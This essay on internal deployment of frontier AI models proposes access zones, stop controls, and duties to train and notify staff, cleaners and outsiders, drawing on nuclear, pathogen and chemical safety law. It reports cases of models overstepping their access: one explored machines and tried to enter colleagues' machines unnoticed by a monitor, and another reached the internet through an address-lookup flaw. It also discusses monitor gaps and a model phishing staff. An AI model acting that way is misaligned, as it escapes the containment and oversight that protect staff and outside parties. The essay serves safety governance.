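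Stix and colleagues' tiered access scheme gives a company somewhere to send requests for exceptions, which many access schemes lack. But the tiers cover only users, so a cleaner who never uses the system isn't in any of them, although she may work near it. Stix and colleagues also want companies to describe a system's capabilities and safeguards to cleared staff before internal use begins, and that wouldn't include her either. The omission reflects their focus on preventing loss of control over a system and the unnoticed accumulation of power by its owner.

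Reporting can show whether access tiers restrict access in practice. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report their criteria for each of three kinds of access: querying an internal model, retraining it and reaching its weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Developers would give the approximate number of employees and contractors in each tier, and the number who can use versions with reduced safety filters. They would also report whether models can increase their own access, which matters because a zone offers little protection if the model inside it can change its own permissions.

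These numbers are a good measure of the insider threat but a poor one of how exposed staff are. Suppose 12 people can use an unfiltered model, and the model could read the personnel records of 500 employees if one password store failed. The report would list only the 12, and a regulator might think the risk was well contained. Adding a column for the number of people within the model's reach would correct this with little extra work, since a developer that had drawn a reachability boundary would already have that number.

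The trigger for a new report has a related weakness. Delaney and colleagues treat the addition of a single tool as a minor change that a developer can mention in its next quarterly report, though they warn that many small changes can add up. But a single tool may be enough to put people in the building at risk. For example, a model that gains control of the lifts could injure someone using them, even though the model is no more capable than before.

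They recommend that developers send the details of access controls to regulators in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could use those details to get around the controls. Confidentiality is sensible for a list of who holds which keys, but it would go too far if it stopped the developer from telling its receptionist which systems the model can operate.

### What the developers have disclosed

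OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. During external deployment, it also protects against misuse and misalignment at scale.

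IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same document, describes training environments with no live internet connection and several layers of isolation, which OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. In the second stage, internal deployment, employees can connect a model to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, the codebase and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, on system-level protections and on real-time monitoring for signs that the model is evading restrictions or leaking data.

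Containment therefore loosens just as the model comes within reach of more people who don't work on it. OpenAI can answer that a model has to pass its alignment tests first, and that an isolated model is no use for office work. That answer depends on how good the tests are. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model produced failures the company's existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

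OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than before, but it still missed some actions. In one missed case, according to OpenAI, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines. It entered some that belonged to the employee it was working for and tried unsuccessfully to enter her colleagues' machines. OpenAI rated this as low severity, which seems fair given that the attempt failed. It failed because of a barrier between employees' machines, which a company that treated all its staff as a single zone wouldn't have had.

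When the monitor pauses a session, the user can review the case and decide whether the model should continue, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The user knows best what she asked for, but she also wants the task finished, and the person at risk may be someone else. A malicious insider would let the model continue. For any action that affects more than the user's own files, a second person from outside her team would be a safer reviewer.

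IT之家 reports that OpenAI also has a "Control Room" that can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each experiment having its own off switch or on the model's cooperation. A similar control would have helped the Anthropic researcher who had to ask Mythos Preview to end an evaluation.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out a chain of approval for larger decisions about how strongly the company must protect a model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. This process is too slow and too senior for everyday decisions, such as whether an engineer may connect the model to another database. OpenAI has been revising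 its rules since August, when eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems.

The tightest access zone that OpenAI has described publicly may be the one for its embedded evaluators. ITPro reports that Apollo Research, one of these evaluators, will see selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the evaluators can read the company's Slack and that only two of the four firms seem to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve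 OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Keeping visitors out of Slack protects the private messages of everyone who uses it. The restriction on conversations is harder to justify as protecting staff, because an office worker who noticed a model doing something strange couldn't tell an outside expert about it in confidence.

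Anthropic's published measures focus on the model weights. When it activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, in May 2025, it announced that two people would have to authorise access to the weights. The same month, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. In its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic still places "sophisticated insiders" out of scope and admits that defending against them would take more security than it had achieved.

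Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, came closer to defining access zones. One of its security levels would stop anyone outside the core research team from accessing raw model weights on their own, with exceptions for business need. A stricter level would confine access to tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging. The September 2025 version adds examples of safeguards for high-stakes internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control.

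Both companies' measures on weights leave much internal use unrestricted, because people can use a model without being able to copy it. Requiring a second person to approve copying the weights also doesn't protect a colleague whose files the model can already delete.

### Limits set by governments

A US review framework reported in 2026 would restrict how a developer's employees could use a model once the company submitted it for review. That would go further than the state laws, which require companies to describe how they manage internal use but let them decide who has access. If the restriction began only on submission, a developer could let its staff use a model for months before submitting it, and the people in its offices would be exposed during that time.

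In June 2026, a US order suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but it is unclear whether the order applied to Anthropic's own staff. An order worded that way could cover a German researcher in San Francisco as well as a customer in Berlin, and export law has a precedent for reading it that broadly. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident. A company may therefore need a licence to share the technology with its own engineer.

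A nationality test for staff could remove the researcher who best understands how to stop a model and leave a less experienced American in charge of it. The test has some logic as a defence against espionage, but it doesn't identify who is in danger. A foreign cleaner with no account would be just as exposed after the order as before.

### Four zones for an imagined developer

The scheme below is an illustration, and there are no reports of a real company using it. The hypothetical developer has 500 staff, one unreleased model and an automated laboratory. None of the zones connects to the office's doors, lifts or fire-suppression system, because none of the model's described tasks requires them.

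| Zone | Who may enter | Model and tools | Connections | Who approves exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open | Anyone with a badge, and escorted visitors | Released models with their normal safeguards | Ordinary office systems | IT department |
| 2. Office | Staff with an account | The unreleased model with its refusals intact. It can read and draft, but can't send, pay or delete | Copies of the user's own files | Safety team |
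| 3. Research | Involved staff and evaluators who have agreed to work with this model | The same model, able to write and run code | Research computers and a checked copy of outside software | Safety team and a representative of other staff |
| 4. Sealed | Named people, approved for one project at a time | Versions with reduced refusals, attack tests, the weights and the laboratory equipment | Nothing outside the zone | Chief safety officer and a board member, both from outside the project |

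The public's risk limit applies to everyone in Zones 1 and 2. An accountant can use the unreleased model in Zone 2 without losing any protection. The looser worker limit applies only in Zones 3 and 4, and only to people who have accepted it for that model. Moving the accountant's desk into Zone 3 and briefing her wouldn't be enough to apply the worker limit to her, although 10 CFR 70.61(f) lets a nuclear fuel factory do something similar.

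| Group | Zone | Risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who work on the model | 3, and 4 for named projects | Worker, for this model only |
| Salespeople and accountants | 1, or 2 with an account | Public |
| Receptionist | 1 | Public |
| Contracted cleaners | 1, and the rooms of 3 and 4 while the model is stopped | Public |
| Embedded evaluators | 3 or 4 for the model they study, otherwise 1 | Worker for that model, if they have agreed personally |
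| Evaluation contractor's staff | 4, which extends to the contractor's test environment | Worker, if they have agreed personally |
| Cloud host's technicians | The machine rooms of 3 and 4 while the model is stopped | Public |
| Software suppliers, sites such as Hugging Face, and the general population | None | Public, even if one safeguard fails |

Including the contractor's environment in Zone 4 is meant to prevent a repeat of Anthropic's experience with Irregular, in which each company believed that the machines were offline. The developer would also have to test whether a zone listed as having "no connections" is actually offline, by trying every way out before the model does. IT之家 reports that on 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access through a flaw in the system that looks up web addresses, and that the company halted training and evaluation of its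 most capable models for 11 days.

Exceptions would probably do more damage than the zones themselves. If the safety team gives a researcher in Zone 3 live internet access for an afternoon to collect data, the model can reach everyone online instead of only the users of the research computers. It would be better for a person to download the data, check it and carry it in. If the developer grants three such requests a week, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a break-in somewhere, the chance of at least one break-in over a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 1 in 7. Whoever approves a request sees only that request's 1 in 1,000 risk, so the developer should cap the yearly total and make every exception expire automatically.

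### Guarding against insiders and protecting staff

Zone 4 must keep insiders from stealing or misusing the most dangerous versions of the model, and it must also keep the model from hurting people. These two goals sometimes require opposite designs.

Security and safety concerns can call for different cleaning arrangements. A security officer following the select-agent rules would have an approved researcher escort the cleaner, perhaps while the laboratory was running. This would protect the weights but put two people near the equipment. A safety officer would send the cleaner in after the equipment was off, possibly alone, when nobody would notice if she removed a disk. The developer can satisfy both officers by switching off the equipment, locking up the storage and still sending an escort.

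Working in pairs creates a similar conflict. A second researcher makes theft harder because both would have to take part. But if each person in the room is equally likely to be seriously injured in an accident, the second researcher doubles the expected casualties. She could watch over a video link instead, which keeps most of the security benefit.

The developer might want exits to lock when an alarm sounds, to stop someone from leaving with the weights, but people fleeing an accident need those exits to open. Building codes generally put escape first. The developer should too, because it can limit theft by other means, such as encryption and caps on how much data can leave the network.

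Secrecy is harder to reconcile with warning people, because the developer has good reasons to hide which room holds the weights and which employees can reach them. The cleaner doesn't need to know either fact, but she does need a notice on the door stating when the equipment is live, what it could do to her and whom to call. If the developer can't write that notice without revealing something valuable, it should keep her out of the room.

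Security and safety also conflict over who can stop the model. A security officer would restrict the stop control, because a saboteur could use it to ruin months of work. A safety officer would put a stop button by every door. The developer could let anyone stop the model but require two named people to restart it. A saboteur could then waste only a few hours of computing time, and a cleaner who saw a robotic arm moving when it should have been off could stop the model without first finding a researcher.

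## Training and notification duties

A stop button helps the cleaner only if she knows when the robotic arm should be still and that nobody will blame her for pressing it. Safety law uses this kind of training to lower risk by changing what people do near a hazard, and sometimes to justify a higher limit. For example, a nuclear fuel factory can apply its workers' thresholds to other people it has trained and informed under 10 CFR 70.61(f).

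The higher limit is only justified if the training taught people something. Suppose a model does something dangerous near a researcher twice a year. She fails to notice 60% of the time, and each time she misses it there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it kills her. Her yearly risk is

2 × 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0012, or 1.2 in 1,000

The initial estimate is above the British worker limit of 1 in 1,000. The developer sends her on a course and assumes that she will now miss only 10%, which lowers the estimate to 0.2 in 1,000. That is still twice the public limit of 0.1 in 1,000, so the developer also uses the course as evidence that she understands the danger and has accepted the level of risk allowed for workers.

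If the course reduces her misses only to 58%, her risk is about 1.16 in 1,000. That exceeds even the limit for workers, while the developer's records list her risk as a fifth of that limit. If she also can't describe what the model might do to her, she hasn't given informed consent, and the developer has only her signature on an attendance sheet.

### Three models from hazardous workplaces

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Instruction to workers* (10 CFR 19.12) requires a licensee to instruct anyone likely to receive an occupational radiation dose of more than 100 millirem in a year. That threshold is the same as the yearly dose limit for a member of the public.

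The duty to train people about radiation risks used to depend on location. An early edition of the NRC's *Instruction Concerning Risks from Occupational Radiation Exposure* describes the duty as covering everyone who worked in or frequented a restricted area. That wording left out workers who received occupational doses elsewhere on the site. The NRC staff advised licensees to train them anyway, because the obvious intent was to train everyone allowed to receive an occupational dose.

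Under the current rule, the licensee has to cover:

- where it stores, moves or uses radioactive material;
- the health risks, and how precautions and protective devices reduce them;
- the safety rules that workers must follow as far as they can control;
- their duty to report promptly anything that could cause a violation or unnecessary exposure;
- how to respond to warnings;
- the reports of their own exposure that they may request.

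When a licensee decides whom to instruct, it must consider what people would do in abnormal situations as well as normal ones. Someone who receives almost no radiation on an ordinary day may still need instruction because of her role in an emergency. Section 19.12 doesn't require anyone to check that workers understood the instruction. A separate rule, 10 CFR 20.1206, requires the licensee to tell workers the estimated doses and the risks before a "planned special exposure", a one-off dose on top of the usual yearly limit, as Tufts University's *Occupational Exposure* notes.

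The Code of Federal Regulations' *Training* (42 CFR 73.15) requires laboratories with dangerous pathogens to train approved people before they enter an area with a pathogen or within 12 months of their approval, whichever comes first. Even approved people who never enter must therefore be trained. Escorted visitors must have training before they enter, based on the risk of the area. Approved people need a refresher every year, or sooner if the laboratory significantly changes its safety or security plans.

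The laboratory must record the date of each person's training, what it covered and how the laboratory verified that the person understood it. It must also give people the contact details of government hotlines that take anonymous reports. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance for Select Agent Regulation Training Requirements* suggests teaching staff what to do if a colleague behaves unsafely or an outsider asks specific questions about security. An AI developer could use both examples unchanged.

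A third model is the hazard communication standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. OSHA's *HCS Final Regulatory text 2012* (2012) names labels, safety data sheets and training as ways to tell employees about hazardous chemicals. According to the text in the US Forest Service's *Hazard Communications*, an employer must give employees "effective information and training" on the chemicals in their work area when they start the job and whenever it introduces a new kind of hazard. The standard has no equivalent of the 100-millirem trigger.

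Employers can choose how to train employees about hazards. According to OCWR, the office that oversees workplace rights in the US Congress, employees must be able to describe the hazards and know how to avoid them, but employers don't have to keep training records. This puts the emphasis on what employees know, though an inspector has to ask them to find out.

For AI, the chemical standard has the best trigger for training, and the pathogen rule has the best recordkeeping requirement. A developer often won't know who has crossed a numerical exposure threshold, because nothing measures exposure to AI risk the way a dosimeter measures radiation. But it does know when it connects a model to the lifts. This creates a new hazard for everyone who uses the lifts, and they need to be told that day rather than at the next annual refresher.

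The chemical standard excludes office workers who encounter hazardous chemicals only in isolated, non-routine instances. An office worker can stay away from a solvent, but a model may have access to her personnel file all day, so AI developers shouldn't copy this exclusion. The standard's rule for contractors is better. If another firm's workers may be exposed to an employer's chemicals, the employer must give that firm access to the data sheets and tell it about precautions. A developer could likewise give the cleaning firm a one-page sheet on what the model can operate.

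### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

In 2026, the EU weakened the AI Act's general duty on AI literacy. Article 4 originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

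A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new version of the duty a binding "obligation of means", so a company must make an effort but needn't achieve a result. The Council had wanted a purely voluntary model and the Parliament a more prescriptive one. The recital explains the change by citing the burden of the old duty, particularly on smaller companies. That concern is reasonable for a small business that uses a chatbot, but much less so for a frontier model developer.

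Article 4 covers staff and other people who operate or use AI systems on the company's behalf. That includes an accountant with access to an internal model, but apparently not a cleaner who only works near it. According to the recital, "affected persons" need AI literacy too, but the article doesn't require anyone to train them. Companies only have to consider the people they will use the system on.

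The Omnibus also didn't settle how much internal use the Act covers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text and shows no change to the definition of "putting into service" or to the exclusions for scientific research and for testing before a system goes into service. A developer could argue that it owes training to an office worker who drafts emails with a model but not to a researcher who attacks the same model in a sealed laboratory, even though the researcher should have the stronger claim to it.

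Even where Article 4 applies, complying with it can't justify a looser risk limit, because a company can comply without showing that anyone learned anything. EU countries are allowed to pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, so a country could require a test of understanding. A developer could also add a test itself, as one of the conditions for access in the internal usage policies that Stix and colleagues propose.

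### Whether training changes behaviour

The best recent evidence comes from training against phishing, in which attackers trick people into clicking on a harmful link or giving away a password. The comparison is useful because a model might send an employee the same kind of message to get her to open a firewall.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, through eight monthly phishing tests in 2023. The centre randomly assigned them to five groups of roughly 3,950. Employees in four groups saw a training page if they clicked the link in a fake email, while those in the fifth, the control group, saw only an error message. Two of the training pages were static and two were interactive, and one of each kind used the email the employee had just fallen for.

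On average, the training groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. This is about the same effect as that of the imaginary course that cut the researcher's misses from 60% to 58%. The choice of email mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a fake message about an Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy.

If a model needs only one employee to click, such small improvements barely reduce its chance of success. In the control group, 31.0% clicked on the vacation email, compared with 29.9% in the trained group with the lowest click rate. If a model sent this email to ten people who decided independently, the chance that at least one would click would be 1 − 0.690¹⁰, or about 98%, without training and about 97% with the best training.

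This is partly because few people took in the lesson. Only people who clicked saw a training page, and in a typical test about a tenth of recipients clicked. More than half of the visits to the pages ended within ten seconds, and under a quarter of users formally completed the material. People who completed the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Among people shown the static pages, those who completed more training were more likely to click later.

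The small effect therefore doesn't show that a researcher would learn nothing from an afternoon with an instructor. But compulsory training didn't do noticeably better. Every employee also had to take a yearly security course, and Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had completed it and how often they clicked. This evidence is weaker because it comes from comparing employees, not from a randomised test. Earlier studies they review found that gains on security quizzes disappear within four or five months, and in one case within a month. If knowledge of AI hazards fades that fast, the benefit of a yearly refresher would be gone for more than half the year.

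An earlier field study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), also found that this kind of training didn't work and could have negative side effects. But it found that employees' reports of suspicious emails could help a company detect phishing effectively without much extra work for its security staff. This suggests a developer should put more effort into teaching people whom to call than how to avoid ever being fooled, since one person's report can protect everyone else.

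Phishing is also a hard test of training, because attackers want the training to fail and can change their messages to get around it. Teaching a cleaner to open a jammed door by hand should work better, since the door won't change in response to the training, though a model might.

### People who supervise agents

Involved staff also have to notice when a model's work is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a silent fault that the checks missed.

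Participants readily recognised faulty work when a check failed, but they often missed faults that no check caught, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the problem, and others saw such evidence and misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, several said they had noticed their inattention only after something went visibly wrong. One stopped checking closely once the system had done well for a while.

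Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test whether training helps, and their programming exercise had much lower stakes than overseeing a model that controls laboratory equipment. Evidence from real workplaces is thin, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on how people oversee AI systems as only beginning. Still, the result of the exercise is a warning for any developer that counts a watchful employee as a safeguard. OpenAI, for example, lets the user decide whether to continue a session that its monitor has paused. The pause is a visible cue, which should help, but the user can still misjudge what she sees.

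People who missed faults felt sure of themselves, so a supervisor's self-assurance is a poor substitute for a test. A developer could plant harmless faults in an agent's work and count how many each supervisor catches. To show with 95% confidence that she misses fewer than 10%, a supervisor would have to catch 29 in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. At one planted fault every working day, that takes about six weeks. Until she has done it, the developer should use her miss rate from before the course in its risk estimate.

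### What a duty would contain

The table adapts these rules to an AI developer.

| | Involved staff | Uninvolved staff, including contracted cleaners | Outside organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | What this model has done in tests, what it can reach, and what nobody has tested | Which doors, machines and personal records the model can affect | Any known way for the model to reach their systems |
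| Warning signs | Plausible work with hidden faults, requests for extra access, gaps in the logs | Equipment that moves when it should be off, unexpected requests for passwords or approvals | Addresses and account names that identify the developer's agents |
| Reporting line | A safety team outside their own, and the regulator | One telephone number, an anonymous option and the stop button | A contact who is always on call and can stop the agent |
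| Right to refuse | They may decline to work with a model without losing their jobs | They may leave the area with pay while the model runs | They can block the agent but can't opt out of the risk |
| After an incident | A full account before the model restarts | What happened, and whether it affected them or their data | Direct notice of what the model accessed or changed, when it did so and which passwords to replace |

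Involved staff would also have to pass a test before the looser limit applied to them, and again whenever the model gained an important new ability or tool. Embedded evaluators would take the same test, because a model can hurt them in the same ways regardless of who employs them. Training would be an extra precaution for uninvolved staff, who wouldn't need a test because the public limit protects them whether or not they remember the briefing.

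The right to refuse needs to be in writing because American law protects employees who refuse work only in narrow circumstances. An OSHA regulation protects an employee who refuses a task in good faith if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury, there is no time to call in an inspector and, where possible, she has first asked the employer to fix the problem. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), in which two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen after a colleague fell through it to his death. A researcher who suspects that a model is hiding its reasoning can't point to a similar physical hazard and would probably struggle to show that the danger was real enough, so the developer's own policy has to protect her.

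People outside the safety team also need access to a reporting line. California's SB 53 requires developers to notify "covered employees" of their whistleblower rights, but that group normally excludes receptionists and cleaners, who may be the first to notice a door locking by itself.

### Why notice can't relax the limit for outsiders

A developer could email a million website owners to warn them that its model might reach their servers. The owners would then know about the danger, but they couldn't inspect the model, stop it or refuse the risk. If the warning allowed the developer to apply the worker limit to them, the developer could increase the permitted risk tenfold just by sending emails.

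Training for third parties would have to give them some real ability to protect themselves, and the developer can't provide such training. It doesn't know who most of them are and has no authority to make them attend a course or take a test. Most would reasonably refuse to spend an afternoon learning about another company's experiment.

Launch law allows a guard at the next pad to face more risk than the public once the operator has notified her, but she belongs to a small, identifiable group with required work at the site. The teacher with the chemistry wiki has no comparable role, so launch law is not a counterexample.

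Nuclear power offers a better precedent. American plants must arrange for people living within about 10 miles to receive emergency instructions every year. These instructions may save lives, but the public radiation dose limit for those people stays the same. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend that AI companies and governments jointly prepare emergency procedures for threats that get past a developer's own controls.

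Notice after an incident can still reduce the harm. A password that a model has copied remains useful until its owner changes it, and an owner who hears after three days can change it 80 days sooner than one who waits 83 days, as Services Australia did. The 72-hour deadline for reports to the state in New York and Illinois would also suit notice to the organisation that the model entered, even when the break-in injures nobody. If developers could show that prompt notice reliably reduced the damage, they could count the reduction in their risk estimates, but the limit itself would not change.

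An outside company can accept more risk by agreeing to take part. An evaluation contractor such as Irregular can learn what a model does, train the people who will host it and let each of them refuse. Those who agree count as involved staff for that model. The security firm whose scanner installed Claude's package had no chance to agree or refuse.
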